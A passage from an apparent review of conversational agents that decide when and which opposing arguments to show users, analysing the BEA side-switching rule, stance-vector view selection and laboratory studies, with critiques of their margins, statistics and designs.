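At the sixth request, the vector's length is just below the lower margin. Any new argument would raise true knowledge by the same amount, but only an opposing one would complete a pair and raise engagement, so the agent switches sides. The user then moves into the zone between the margins. Under the natural reading of step 4, the agent grants the seventh request and then the eighth, because the vector has grown on each of the last three turns. If the user carries on, they will hear all eight supporting arguments and only one opposing argument, without ever reaching the upper margin.

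This happens because true knowledge rises with every new argument, whichever side it supports. The vector therefore grows even while the user keeps hearing arguments for the same side, so a test that checks only for growth will almost always favour the user's request.

Now suppose that, on turn 7, the user says the opposing argument is false. The false-knowledge score drops from 1 to 0.67 and the vector's length from 1.23 to 0.97. If the user goes back to asking for support, the agent will override the next five requests before the length passes the lower margin again. The objection therefore raises the number of opposing arguments from one to six. The effect would go in the same direction in BEA's debate but be much smaller, because this score is an average over ten subtopics there.

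In step 4, Aicher and colleagues' software may have used a stricter test than simple growth. In their laboratory study of 30 people, the agent itself chose the side 153 times, or about five times per person in conversations of around 22 arguments.

### Do the margins identify one-sided users?

In the paper that introduced the model, Aicher and colleagues describe the margins as lying between 0 and 1. The averages in the same paper give larger values:

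lower margin = √(0.205² + 0.763² + 0.337² + 0.863²) ≈ 1.22

upper margin = √(0.321² + 0.764² + 0.512² + 0.924²) ≈ 1.34

The numbers under each square root are the group's mean scores for engagement, relevance, true knowledge and false knowledge. Both margins are calculated from these means; Aicher and colleagues did not report them. If their software instead averaged the lengths of individual users' vectors, the margins would be somewhat higher, but no more than about 1.29 and 1.45, given the published standard deviations.

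Margins below 1 would make little sense for these vectors. A user who disputes nothing has a false-knowledge score of 1, so their vector has a length of at least 1 and would exceed both margins before they heard any arguments. Dividing all lengths and margins by 2, the largest possible length, would lower the margins to 0.61 and 0.67 without changing the agent's decisions.

The more serious problem is which users fall on which side of the margins. Consider three hypothetical users:

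| User | Relevance | Engagement | True knowledge | False knowledge | Length | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: has heard no opposing arguments | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.28 | Between the margins |
| B: same as A, but finds every subtopic highly relevant | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.42 | Above the upper margin |
| C: has explored both sides, but finds the subtopics less relevant and has disputed a few arguments | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.14 | Below the lower margin |

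User A has heard a tenth of the material, all from one side, but the rule does not necessarily classify them as strongly one-sided. User B has heard the same arguments and can keep asking for more from that side, because the agent will grant every request as long as the vector does not shrink. User C's engagement score is much higher than the average in either group of the online study, yet the agent will override C's requests whenever another argument scores better.

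A's calculated value is close enough to the lower margin that averaging individual lengths could, in the extreme case, put A just below it. B and C would stay in the same zones, except that B could fall between the margins if the upper margin were 1.42 or higher.

Relevance and false knowledge account for most of the length because their scores are usually high. At the lower margin, they make up about 90% of the squared length, while engagement, the only score that depends on the balance between sides, makes up less than 3%. The margins may also fit other groups of users poorly. In the later laboratory study, the mean scores of people who always got the arguments they requested give a length of 1.31, well above the lower margin, even though that margin came from people using the same kind of policy.

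The online study did not test how well people reasoned, so the margins are not tied to any measure of good judgement. They also come from whole conversations, but the agent starts applying them at the sixth request, when even a curious user has heard little.

Aicher and colleagues acknowledged that margins are difficult to define and recommended considering other criteria as well, such as separate margins for each score, extreme values of 0 or 1, and large differences between subtopics. A separate margin for engagement would work for all three hypothetical users. A and B score 0, below the interest group's average of 0.205, and C scores 0.5, above the random group's 0.321, so the agent would challenge A and B but not C. The engagement formula would still be flawed, but the decision would depend on whether the user had heard both sides.

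### Simpler rules

An agent can also use rules that don't require a four-part model of the user to decide when to present the other side. The drawbacks below are inferred from how each rule works, not from an experiment comparing them.

| Rule | Annoyance | Coherence | User's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch according to the 2023 rule | Occasional, when the agent overrides a request | Related to the request, but possibly on the other side | Partial: the user can go back, but the agent may override the next request |
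| Oppose the user every turn | Likely to build up, since the challenge never stops | Good, if each reply addresses the user's latest point | Low: the user can mainly change the subject or leave |
| Show both sides once at the start | Low | Good at first, but the arguments may not fit what the user asks later | High after the opening |
| Challenge only on request | Very low | Good | High |

The laboratory study gives some evidence on the first row. People rejected arguments 65 times with the switching agent and 3 times with the interest policy, but people who hear more opposing arguments will reject more of them. Requests to go back are a better sign of annoyance, and these were rare, with 8 for the switching agent and 1 for the interest policy.

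Opposing the user on every turn is the easiest rule to build with a language model, because it takes only one instruction. *Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) proposes something close to it. Its prompt creates four characters, called parrots, that question the user's assumptions, rebut their arguments, offer alternatives and point out fallacies. The prompt sets no fixed order for the parrots and no threshold for when they challenge the user. When a user asked how to persuade their parents to buy a new smartphone, all three models tested began by questioning why the user needed one. The prompt includes a warning not to overwhelm the user with many parrots at once, which limits how many speak but not how long they keep challenging the user.

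Someone who asks for help with persuasion and is asked about their motives may find the questions useful, or may try another chatbot. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025), which proposes a devil's advocate for explanations of AI decisions, predicts difficulties because users are used to helpful assistants. It suggests starting with simple explanations and introducing harder challenges as users become comfortable. This would provide a rough schedule, but the agent would need to recognise when users are comfortable.

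An agent that shows both sides at the start doesn't need to estimate which side a user favors. In an experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants rated their confidence in two possible answers to a question, then used a chatbot to decide between them. One group first had to read an argument for each answer, generated by the researchers with ChatGPT 3.5, and could then ask whatever they liked. This approach is fair and easy to explain, but it can't adjust when someone reads both arguments and then spends twenty minutes asking about one.

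The start of a conversation may also be the wrong time to switch to the opposing side. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) examined people who had access to a language model at different stages of writing an essay. Among those with enough time, late access reduced *myside bias*, the tendency to present mainly arguments for one's own side, compared with no access. Of the 48 people with late access and enough time, 15 became less one-sided while they had the model. Eight of these had initially given only arguments against the proposal, and they added an average of 2.22 arguments in favour that also appeared in the model's responses. People with too little time added an average of only 0.68 arguments during late access.

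This suggests that opposing arguments are most useful to some people as a check on a view they have already worked out. It is only indirect evidence for an agent that switches sides, because these participants chose what to ask, and most of the 48 did not become less one-sided. A designer could still ask users to write down their reasons first and then show them the missing side, without calculating a vector.

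An agent that challenges users only on request best protects their control and suits people who already want their views tested. But few people ask. In the laboratory study's interest group, only 15% of requests were for arguments that did not match the user's opinion. Users who want opposing arguments are also less likely to need an agent that introduces them.

### When a language model decides

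By 2025, researchers had built language models into several systems that decide when to speak. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), which concerns devil's advocates in groups, lists the ways designers had already timed an agent's contributions: predicting the next speaker, waiting for a wake word, taking a set turn and intervening proactively. Only proactive intervention clearly requires the agent to judge whether the conversation needs a contribution.

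Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, built an agent that can join a conversation without being addressed. A language model generates possible thoughts during the conversation, and the agent decides when to speak by rating them for what the researchers call intrinsic motivation to participate. A designer could presumably make one-sidedness a reason to speak, but the rating concerns the agent's own contribution, not how fully the user has explored a question.

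In *LLM Wardens* (2026), a second language model monitors a conversation in which another party may be trying to persuade the user. It rates the risk as low, medium or high, and warns the user only when the risk is medium or high. The warning is two or three sentences long and includes one concrete action to take. This rule is adaptive, but it responds to the other party's behaviour, so a user who builds a one-sided belief without outside pressure would not trigger it.

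The devil's advocate in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) uses one component to summarise the majority view in a group discussion and another to acknowledge that view before offering a gentle counter-argument. The summary helps the agent find something to argue against, but it does not measure how much of the other side the group has already considered.

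The system in *How Different, or Different How?* (October 2026) selects views according to the user's stance, but even it follows a fixed sequence within each conversation. At the start, it chooses how far its viewpoints may differ from the user's. It then presents five viewpoints and asks for written answers to the same five questions after each one. It uses the depth of these answers to choose a better distance for later sessions, but no answer changes the current sequence, even if the user becomes more open-minded after the second viewpoint.

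None of these systems decides when to present an opposing argument by estimating how one-sidedly a user has explored a question. Most either follow a fixed course or respond to something else. The 2023 rule would be hard to copy directly because an open-ended chatbot has no fixed set of arguments. Such a chatbot could still count the arguments it has given on each side and ask users where they stand.

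Letting a language model decide when to switch might work better than a fixed threshold, but the evidence is mixed. *SoCRATES* (2026) tested models as mediators in simulated conflicts. Early interventions worked best when the mediator had to calm emotions or reframe people's positions, and later ones worked best when it had to keep track of a long, complicated dispute. Stronger models followed these patterns more closely than weaker ones. Mediation is a different task from arguing the other side, but an agent that always waits for five requests cannot adjust its timing this way.

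*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found no overall advantage for adaptive timing in simulated conversations where language models gradually depart from an assigned character. The researchers compared reminders on a fixed schedule with reminders that had the same content but were triggered by a threshold. The threshold version did not keep the characters more stable, and it intervened at least as often. One explanation is that a threshold can respond only after the drift is large enough to cross it, whereas a schedule can act earlier. The study tested only one trigger, and the conditions came from separate runs, so the result does not count against adaptive timing in general. But the same delay affects any agent that waits for a user to become measurably one-sided.

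Researchers know even less about how often an agent should intervene. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) compares language models' timing with people's preferences about when an AI should join a group chat. People tended to agree when a message gave the AI an obvious opening, such as a direct question about a bus fare. An opposing argument rarely has such an opening, because the user has asked for something else. The data also cover only one interjection at a time, so they cannot show how a user who has accepted one interruption would feel about more.

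## Choosing which opposing view to show

An agent that presents the opposing side must choose which of its arguments to show. BEA picks the argument that most widens the user's exploration, treating every argument as simply for or against the claim. Disagreements are rarely that simple. Suppose a user thinks hunting should stay legal because it provides food and because a day in the woods does people good. One opponent replies that nobody with a supermarket nearby needs to kill wild animals to eat. Another accepts hunting for food but thinks killing animals for recreation is cruel. The user might score 4 and both opponents 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly against hunting) to 5 (strongly for it).

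Opposing views can differ in how strongly they oppose the user's view and in which part of it they dispute. A single for-or-against score records only how strongly a view opposes the user's. An agent that compares only these scores has no reason to prefer one of two views that are both two points from the user's, even though the user would have to defend a different belief against each.

### How different a view should be

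The usual argument for choosing views by their distance from the user's own comes from *social judgment theory*, which the psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set out in 1961. According to the theory, people judge a message by comparing it with the position they already hold. The range of opinions around that position that they find acceptable is the *latitude of acceptance*. The opinions they find objectionable make up the *latitude of rejection*, and those in between, about which they have no strong feelings, make up the *latitude of noncommitment*. The user in the example might accept a shorter hunting season, be indifferent to a ban on lead shot and reject a ban on hunting.

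People also tend to see an acceptable message as closer to their own view than it is, and an objectionable one as further away. A view close to the user's therefore adds little, while the user may dismiss one that is too far away. A distant view can even backfire. *Proattitudinal versus counterattitudinal messages* (Zhao and Fink, 2021) reports a boomerang effect in an experiment with 458 people, where a message against people's existing view moved their beliefs away from the position it argued for.

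The theory predicts that a message persuades most when it is as far from the person's view as possible without entering the latitude of rejection. To find that point, an agent has to know both where the user stands and how much disagreement the user tolerates. The textbook site A First Look explains that this is why a point on a continuum does not adequately represent an opinion. Two users may both score 4 on a scale of attitudes to hunting, but the one who cares more about it will probably reject more of the alternatives. The theory is about changing attitudes, however, and the most persuasive distance may not be the one that makes people think hardest.

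### Measuring distance by concept

Plenz, Heinisch and colleagues (2025), in *From Argumentation to Deliberation*, developed a finer description of a position, the *perspectivized stance vector*. It records whether someone is for, against or neutral on each of several concepts within a question. Their example compares two people who are arguing about a ban on hunting:

| Concept | Opponent of the ban | Supporter of the ban | Relation |
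|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting for food | For | Against | Disagree |
| Trophy hunting | Against | Against | Agree |
| Sustainability | For | For | Agree |
| Eating meat | For | Neutral | Neither |

A single score would show only that these two people are on opposite sides. Plenz and colleagues use the vectors to suggest a compromise that bans trophy hunting and reduces other hunting to a sustainable amount. They also found common ground in real arguments from a debating website, where both hunters and environmentalists condemned poaching.

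In *How Different, or Different How?*, Tarvirdians, Lorena and Oertel tested what changes when a dialogue system uses these vectors to select views. They built two versions with the same selection rule and the same 364 stored views on hunting. One version gave each view a score from 1 to 5, and the other recorded each view's stance on five concepts: "hunt game", "hunter", "while hunting animals", "outdoor activity" and "good". The odd wording comes from ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts from which Plenz and colleagues had drawn 100 for this question.

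The choice of concepts limits what the vectors can capture. Tarvirdians and colleagues preferred concepts on which the stored views varied, were seldom neutral and differed clearly between supporters and opponents of hunting. The last criterion favours concepts that follow the overall split for or against hunting, although the vectors are meant to capture other differences. Three of the five concepts are also nearly the same. "Trophy hunting" and "hunting for food" would probably have captured more differences in kind between views.

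On the five-point scale, the distance between a user and a view is the difference between their scores:

d = |user's score − view's score|

For the vectors, the system writes each stance as three digits. Against is (1, 0, 0), neutral is (0, 1, 0) and for is (0, 0, 1). It then adds up the differences over all three digits of all five concepts:

d = Σ |user's digit − view's digit|

If the user supports hunting game and the view opposes it, two of the three digits differ, so this concept adds 2 to the distance. A concept on which they match adds nothing, so with five concepts the distance ranges from 0 to 10 in steps of 2.

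By this formula, moving from "for" to "neutral" also adds 2, so for a user who favours outdoor activity, a neutral view counts as being as distant as an opposing one. Plenz and colleagues avoid this in several of their comparisons by treating a neutral stance as neither agreement nor disagreement.

### One selection step

Users first write down their own view, and a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, converts the text into a score or a vector. A *bandit algorithm*, which chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, then sets the *distance bound*, the farthest a selected view may be from the user's. It usually picks the bound that has drawn the best-justified answers on average so far, and occasionally picks one at random.

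Each person took part in only one session, so the algorithm could not learn how much difference a particular user would tolerate. This is a limitation if, as social judgment theory holds, tolerance varies from person to person.

Once it has a bound, the system selects each view in three steps:

1. Set aside the views that the user has already seen and those beyond the bound.
2. Count how many stances each remaining view would add that no earlier view contained. This count is the view's *novelty*.
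3. Show the view with the highest novelty. If several tie, show the one closest to the user, and choose at random if they are equally close.

If no unseen view is within the bound, the system shows the nearest one anyway.

Here is the rule at work with three concepts and a bound of 4. The user supports hunting for food, opposes trophy hunting and supports hunting as an outdoor activity. At the start, every view is equally novel, so the system has shown one that matches the user on all three concepts. Four people's views remain:

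| Whose view | Hunting for food | Trophy hunting | Outdoor activity | Distance | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Against | Against | For | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | For | Against | Against | 2 | 1 |
| Carla | Against | Against | Neutral | 4 | 2 |
| Dev | Against | Neutral | Against | 6 | 3 |

Dev's view is the most novel but lies beyond the bound, so the system shows Carla's. On the next turn, Ana's view adds nothing because Carla has already opposed hunting for food, so the system shows Ben's, which adds an objection to hunting as an outdoor activity. Because Ana and Ben are equally far from the user, the system needs the vectors rather than a single score to pick the one who disputes something new.

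The choice of Carla is harder to defend, because she makes the same objection as Ana and the user would learn no more from her. She is chosen only because she takes no position on outdoor activity, which the rule counts as a new stance.

### What 63 people saw and understood

Tarvirdians and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through personal networks, and 63 of 79 completed the online study. The system used the five-point scale for 31 of them and the vectors for 32. Afterwards, each participant tried to reconstruct a randomly chosen one of the five views they had seen by marking whether it was for, neutral on or against each of the five concepts.

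| Outcome | Five-point scale | Stance vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct sequences of distances | 6 | 24 |
| Concept stances covered, out of 15 (mean) | 11.0 | 13.7 |
| Sessions that covered all 15 | 1 of 31 | 22 of 32 |
| Depth of reasons, from 0 to 1 (mean) | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Concepts reconstructed correctly (chance: 33.3%) | 43.9% | 48.7% |

The 15 concept stances are the three possible stances on each of five concepts. With the vectors, users heard more of these stances and in more varied orders.

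The rule causes the repetition under the simple scale. For a user with a score of 3 and a bound of 1, the system shows a view that scores 3, then one that scores 2 and one that scores 4, in either order. No new scores remain within the bound, so every view now has a novelty of zero, and the tie-break returns to views that score 3. Ten participants got exactly this pattern. Across all the sessions with the scale, 52.9% of the views had the same score as the user, although the system was meant to show people alternatives.

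The scale is only partly responsible, because the bandit algorithm set the narrowest bound in 21 of these 31 sessions, and a tie-break that favoured distant views would have produced different sequences. To isolate the bound's effect, the researchers reran the selection rule for every possible user at every bound. At the widest bound, the vectors always covered all 15 concept stances, while the scale covered 12.7 on average. At the narrowest, the vectors averaged 9.1 and the scale 8.3, so the vectors lose much of their advantage when the system has to stay close to the user's view. Coverage as a measure also favours the vectors, because their novelty rule counts the same concept stances.

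The broader selection did not detectably improve understanding. Participants in the vector group reconstructed slightly more concepts correctly, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.72 to 2.06, so the true effect could be anything from a modest loss to a doubling of the odds. A study of this size could have detected only large effects, so it is still unclear whether the vectors help people understand other views.

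The results give social judgment theory mixed support. Participants gave equally deep reasons whether a view was close to their own or far from it, which would be unexpected if they had been dismissing distant views. In the vector group, however, the odds of reconstructing a concept correctly fell by about a third for each additional concept on which the participant and the view differed.

The order of the views may not have helped. The novelty rule favours views that differ from the user's on many concepts, and in 27 of the 32 vector sessions, the second view was as far from the user's as the bound allowed. Later views were closer, so users met the sharpest disagreement almost immediately. A gradual approach would fit the theory better.

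### Why neutral positions caused the most trouble

Disagreement alone did not seem to make a view hard to understand. Participants were right on 55.6% of the concepts where they and the view took the same side, and on 51.2% where they took opposite sides. Where at least one of them was neutral, accuracy dropped to 34.9%, barely better than guessing. Participants did worst on concepts where only they were neutral, answering 11 of 45 correctly.

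One possible explanation is that people remember a position better when they have one of their own to compare it with. Someone who has never thought about hunting as an outdoor activity may not notice what another person thinks of it. People also remember what someone said more easily than they notice what was left out. If this explanation is right, users may learn least about the aspects of a question they have not considered, even though a new view could add the most there.

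But the labels may be wrong. When Tarvirdians and colleagues had the views labelled a second time, the two sets of labels differed on 62% of the concepts that the first had marked as neutral, compared with 12% of the others. Participants may sometimes have understood a view correctly and been marked wrong. The labels for participants' own stances were also unstable, as 10 of 25 neutral ones changed when the researchers measured them again. Plenz and colleagues had found the same problem with an older model, GPT-4o, which often labelled neutral stances as negative.

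"Neutral" also covers two situations. A person may have considered hunting as an outdoor activity and remained undecided, or may not have mentioned it. An agent that asked users directly about each concept could tell these apart and would not count an omission as a disagreement.

### Stored arguments or generated ones

The hunting system retrieves its views from a collection and shows them unchanged. Until recently, nearly all agents of this kind worked similarly. The survey *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (2024) found that almost every chatbot it examined retrieved its replies and none generated them.

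Retrieval can only offer views that people have already written. Five concepts with three possible stances each allow 243 positions, and the hunting collection contains 35 of them. When the researchers reran the vector version at the narrowest bound, it found no suitable unseen view for 52.5% of its selections and used the nearest one instead. A language model could, in principle, write a view for any of the 243 positions.

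Language models tend to produce the same few arguments. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared 1,039 human contributions to 195 New York Times debates with essays by five leading models. They found that 65.3% of the humans' main arguments had no close match in the same debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models advised people to keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued something similar, but others discussed religious purification or how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures.

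Asking for variety helps up to a point. When Kim and colleagues prompted the models to make their essays as different as possible, a typical model produced about half of the distinct human arguments. All five models together produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that only one person had made. The models' supporting reasons were also more general and hedged, while people more often cited a particular case, such as flood protection before Hurricane Sandy. An agent that just asks a model for a counter-argument may therefore give users the objection they are most likely to know already. This matters less for someone who has heard no objections. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the rarer arguments were better.

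Inaccuracy is now a much weaker objection to generating the opposing view with a model. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra argue for policies in conversations with 1,500 British adults and prompted it to persuade with facts and evidence. An automated check rated 95.7% of its 12,681 factual claims as accurate. The prompt and the checking method came from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which GPT-4o scored only 62% with this kind of prompt.

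The check is fairly lenient, counting any claim that scores above 50 out of 100 as accurate. Even so, about a quarter of the conversations with checkable claims had at least one that failed, though many of the failures scored exactly 50. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders they tested and others were far less accurate. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims, so an agent's designers cannot rely on users to catch its errors. Stored arguments can be just as false, but an editor can check each one before any user sees it.

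Retrieval works worst when an argument has to answer what the user has just said. In *Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues*, Farag, Brand and colleagues (2023) had five postgraduate students play a chatbot in 183 conversations about veganism, Brexit and COVID-19 vaccination. Software offered the students arguments from the debating site Kialo, ranked by how well their words matched the participant's last message. The students used stored arguments in about 66% of their replies and edited roughly three quarters of the ones they chose. Only 21% of their choices came from the software's top ten suggestions, so matching words was evidently a poor guide to relevance.

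The students' work seems to have helped. After talking to them, participants' agreement that people on the other side had good reasons rose by an average of 0.35 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.08 for people who chatted with a bot about holidays or weekends. Farag and colleagues also trained a bot to retrieve and adapt Kialo arguments as the students had done. Agreement rose by 0.22 among people who talked to that bot, which was not significantly different from the rise in the holiday-chat group. The bot used a far weaker language model than current ones, so a modern version might come closer to the students' result.

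Generated arguments can address a particular claim from the start. *ArguMentor* (Pitre and Luther, 2024) describes a reading tool that highlights the main claims in an opinion article and uses a version of GPT-3.5 to write a rebuttal beside each one. In a test, 24 people read one article without the tool and then another with it, and they listed significantly more counter-arguments after using it. Three experienced debaters compared counter-arguments from the two conditions. In the 35 comparisons where all three agreed, they preferred the ones written after using the tool 71% of the time. Since everyone used the tool second, practice may account for some of the improvement. Pitre and Luther also report that the rebuttals were sometimes vague, especially about recent events missing from the model's training data.

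A designer can combine the two methods. The agent could use stance vectors to find a stored human argument that disputes something new, then have a language model rewrite it to answer the user's last message, as the students did by hand. The model might replace a specific case with a generality or add a false detail, so the agent should also let the user see the original.

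## Laboratory tests of agents that switch sides

Aicher and colleagues tested the 2023 switching rule in two laboratory studies about the claim that marriage is an outdated institution. The first study compared the switching agent with the interest policy among 60 people. The second, with 56 people, also varied whether an animated figure gestured as it spoke.

### Sixty people and two policies

In October 2022, Aicher and colleagues invited 60 people aged 22 to 41 to a university laboratory and paid each $10 for about an hour. Participants answered two questions to show that they understood how to use BEA, practised with it, and then talked to it aloud until they had heard at least 20 arguments. Thirty used the switching agent, and the other thirty used the interest policy, which also suggested arguments to suit them when they seemed to be losing interest.

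| Outcome | Switching agent | Interest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective user engagement (mean) | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| True knowledge (mean) | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Personal relevance (mean) | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| False knowledge (mean; high means few objections) | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| People who changed sides | 11 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Interest in the topic afterwards, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.97 | 3.20 |
| Requests that went against the user's own view | 43% | 15% |
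| Arguments rejected | 65 | 3 |
| Returns to the previous argument | 8 | 1 |

Both groups talked for about 34 minutes and heard about 22 arguments, so conversation length does not explain the differences between them. These figures also mean that most people stopped soon after the required minimum, so the study cannot show whether users would put up with a switching agent if they could leave after three arguments.

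### Scores that the rule was designed to raise

The difference in engagement is less impressive than it looks because Aicher and colleagues designed the agent to produce it. Its switching rule picks arguments to raise engagement and true knowledge. The researchers then used these same two scores, along with relevance and false knowledge, to judge whether users had left their self-imposed filter bubbles.

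The engagement result shows that the software ran as designed, but not that anyone's belief became less one-sided. A script that asked for a supporting argument 22 times would get a higher engagement score from the switching agent than from the interest policy, even though a script has no beliefs, because the switching agent would give it some opposing arguments. The software was still worth checking, since the rule could have failed in a real conversation, for example if speech recognition had misread too many requests.

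The other two scores are less circular because they depend on how users react, and they hardly differed between the groups. Personal relevance was 0.80 with the switching agent and 0.78 with the interest policy. The false-knowledge scores are based on only nine times that a participant called an argument incorrect, two of them in the switching group. One irritated participant could have accounted for several of the other seven.

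Aicher and colleagues also give separate results for two of the ten subtopics, law and children. Engagement averaged 0.82 in the switching group and 0.21 in the interest group for law, and 0.66 and 0.35 for children. The switching group also heard much more of both subtopics, with true-knowledge scores of 0.83 against 0.45 for law and 0.47 against 0.25 for children. If the overall true-knowledge score is a plain average of the ten subtopics, as it is in the model, the switching group must have averaged about 0.23 on the other eight and the interest group about 0.26, so these two subtopics cannot be typical. The agent seems to have done more to balance the two sides than to broaden the range of subtopics.

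### Significance that does not fit the averages

Aicher and colleagues report that the groups differed significantly on all four scores. For personal relevance, they give a p-value below 0.001 and a medium effect size, although the means differ by only 0.02 and the standard deviations are about ten times that difference. The p-value may be so low because the test treated each person's ten subtopic ratings as separate observations, making 30 people count as 300. But even with 300 observations, a t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.2. The researchers used a rank-based test, which can give a somewhat different result, but such a large difference between the p-values is hard to explain.

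The effect size for engagement is also puzzling. Aicher and colleagues report r = 0.92 from a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the scores and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The usual formula is

r = Z / √N

where Z is the standardised test statistic and N is the number of observations. With two equal groups, r cannot exceed about 0.87, and it gets that high only if every score in one group is above every score in the other. The engagement scores clearly overlapped, since their standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.26. From the means and standard deviations, r should be about 0.3, which is a medium effect.

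The engagement difference remains despite these problems. It is much larger than the difference in relevance, and the rule makes it almost inevitable. But the reported p-values and effect sizes are a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, so the raw counts deserve more weight.

### What users asked for

The most informative result is the change in users' requests, because the agent controls which arguments it gives but not which ones people ask for. Only 15% of requests in the interest group went against the user's own view, compared with 43% of the switching group's requests that named a side.

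That last condition matters, because people in the switching group often let the agent choose the side. They named one in 207 requests, compared with 469 in the interest group. If both percentages apply to these requests, the approximate numbers are:

| Type of request | Switching agent | Interest policy |
|---|---|---|
| For the user's own side | 118 | 399 |
| For the opposing side | 89 | 70 |

The switching group asked for the opposing side only slightly more often than the interest group. If the 15% instead refers to all the arguments the interest group heard, that group made about 98 such requests, more than the switching group. Either way, the main difference is that people in the switching group asked for their own side far less often.

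The timing suggests that the agent caused this change. During the first five requests, before the agent could intervene, people in both groups tended to ask for arguments for their own side. After about the eleventh argument, users of the switching agent asked for the two sides almost equally often or stopped naming a side. The 43% covers the whole conversation, so the share was probably higher towards the end.

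It is less clear why people changed. They may have become curious about the other side, as the designers hoped. They may also have learned that naming a side was pointless because the agent might override them. Or they may have guessed what the researchers wanted, since they were in a university laboratory and the agent told them several times that it was suggesting the opposing view instead of the argument they had requested. All three would lead to fewer requests for the user's own side, but only curiosity gives much reason to expect the habit to continue after the study.

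The rejections and returns do not settle the matter. Users of the switching agent rejected far more arguments, as expected when people hear more opposing arguments, but they also said they preferred 71 arguments, not far below the interest group's 87. The number of returns is uncertain because the results section lists eight for the switching group and the discussion mentions only one. By either count, users seldom returned, although that was the easiest way to leave an argument they had not asked for.

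### Opinions and interest after the conversation

Eleven people changed sides with the switching agent and two with the interest policy. A Fisher exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.01. The rule does not guarantee this result, since a user can hear any number of opposing arguments and keep the same opinion.

The average opinion, however, shifted more in the interest group. On a scale where 5 means full agreement that marriage is outdated, that group's mean rose from 3.09 to 3.63, while the switching group's rose from 2.78 to 3.07. The interest group had heard more than twice as many arguments for the claim as against it, so a drift towards the claim is unsurprising. In the switching group, people who moved in opposite directions would partly have cancelled each other out, so the averages alone might suggest that the interest policy had changed opinions more.

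The results also do not show that the rule's careful timing made a difference. In the earlier online test of 102 people, more people also changed sides with randomly chosen arguments than with the interest policy. Hearing more of the other side may be enough, whatever rule is used.

Interest in the topic rose from 3.47 to 3.97 in the switching group and fell from 3.67 to 3.20 in the interest group. Aicher and colleagues suggest that people in the interest group had heard enough about the topic. The rise in the switching group would reassure designers who worry that opposing arguments drive users away, but the second laboratory study did not find the same benefit.

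### Adding gestures

For the second study, the researchers gave BEA a full-body animated figure that spoke its replies. *Exploring the Impact of Non-Verbal Virtual Agent Behavior on User Engagement* (Aicher, Matsuda and colleagues, 2024) compared 27 people who saw the figure gesture with 29 who saw it stay mostly still. A fuller analysis, apparently of the same 56 people, also split them by policy, into four groups of 13 to 15.

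Most of the figure's gestures were general hand and arm movements, which the software drew from a set of 25. The figure might move its arms in a circle while introducing a whole aspect of the debate, or point at the diagram of arguments when mentioning it. It made one gesture per turn and did not repeat any within five turns. The researchers left out movements that could suggest approval or disapproval, such as a thumbs up or crossed arms, and kept the face neutral. Even the "static" figure moved its lips and occasionally shifted its weight.

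Participants again had to hear at least 20 arguments. After every turn, they answered questions in a pop-up window about whether the argument contributed to the discussion, whether its presentation was motivating and whether they were satisfied with the dialogue so far. They also filled in longer questionnaires before and after the conversation. All ratings below are on scales from 1 to 5.

| Outcome (mean) | Interest policy, static | Switching agent, static | Interest policy, gestures | Switching agent, gestures |
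|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective user engagement, 0 to 1 | 0.291 | 0.472 | 0.305 | 0.473 |
| Agreement with the claim, before and after | 3.07, 3.33 | 2.64, 2.79 | 2.92, 3.31 | 2.86, 3.00 |
| Interest in the topic, before and after | 3.07, 2.87 | 2.86, 2.64 | 2.92, 3.92 | 3.14, 4.00 |
| Liked the arguments | 2.93 | 1.79 | 3.69 | 3.21 |
| Found the arguments relevant | 3.27 | 2.64 | 4.00 | 3.93 |
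| Combined rating of the arguments | 3.12 | 2.42 | 3.96 | 3.60 |
| Found the dialogue unpleasant | 2.27 | 3.29 | 1.77 | 2.07 |
| Focused attention | 2.89 | 2.29 | 3.64 | 3.60 |
| Trust in the agent | 2.80 | 2.71 | 3.24 | 3.11 |

Engagement was again higher with the switching agent, and gestures made almost no difference to it. The circularity objection applies here too. When the gesture and static groups are combined, the means for all four exploration scores under both policies match those of the first, 60-person study to two decimal places. This is puzzling because new samples of this size would normally differ by more. The questionnaire answers differ too much for the second sample to be simply the first with four people removed, but unless the match is explained, it is safer not to treat these scores as an independent replication.

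Opinions did not change significantly in any group. The average opinion moved slightly towards the claim in all four groups, and about twice as far with the interest policy as with the switching agent, much as in the first study. The groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a modest change, and averages do not show how many people changed sides. The study therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier finding that more people change sides with the switching agent.

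In the later study, interest in the topic depended on whether the agent gestured, not on its policy. Interest rose by about a point with gestures and fell by about 0.2 points without them. Among people who saw the static figure, the switching policy had no advantage over the interest policy, so the earlier increase in interest may have been due to chance or to something specific to the first study.

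### What gestures improved

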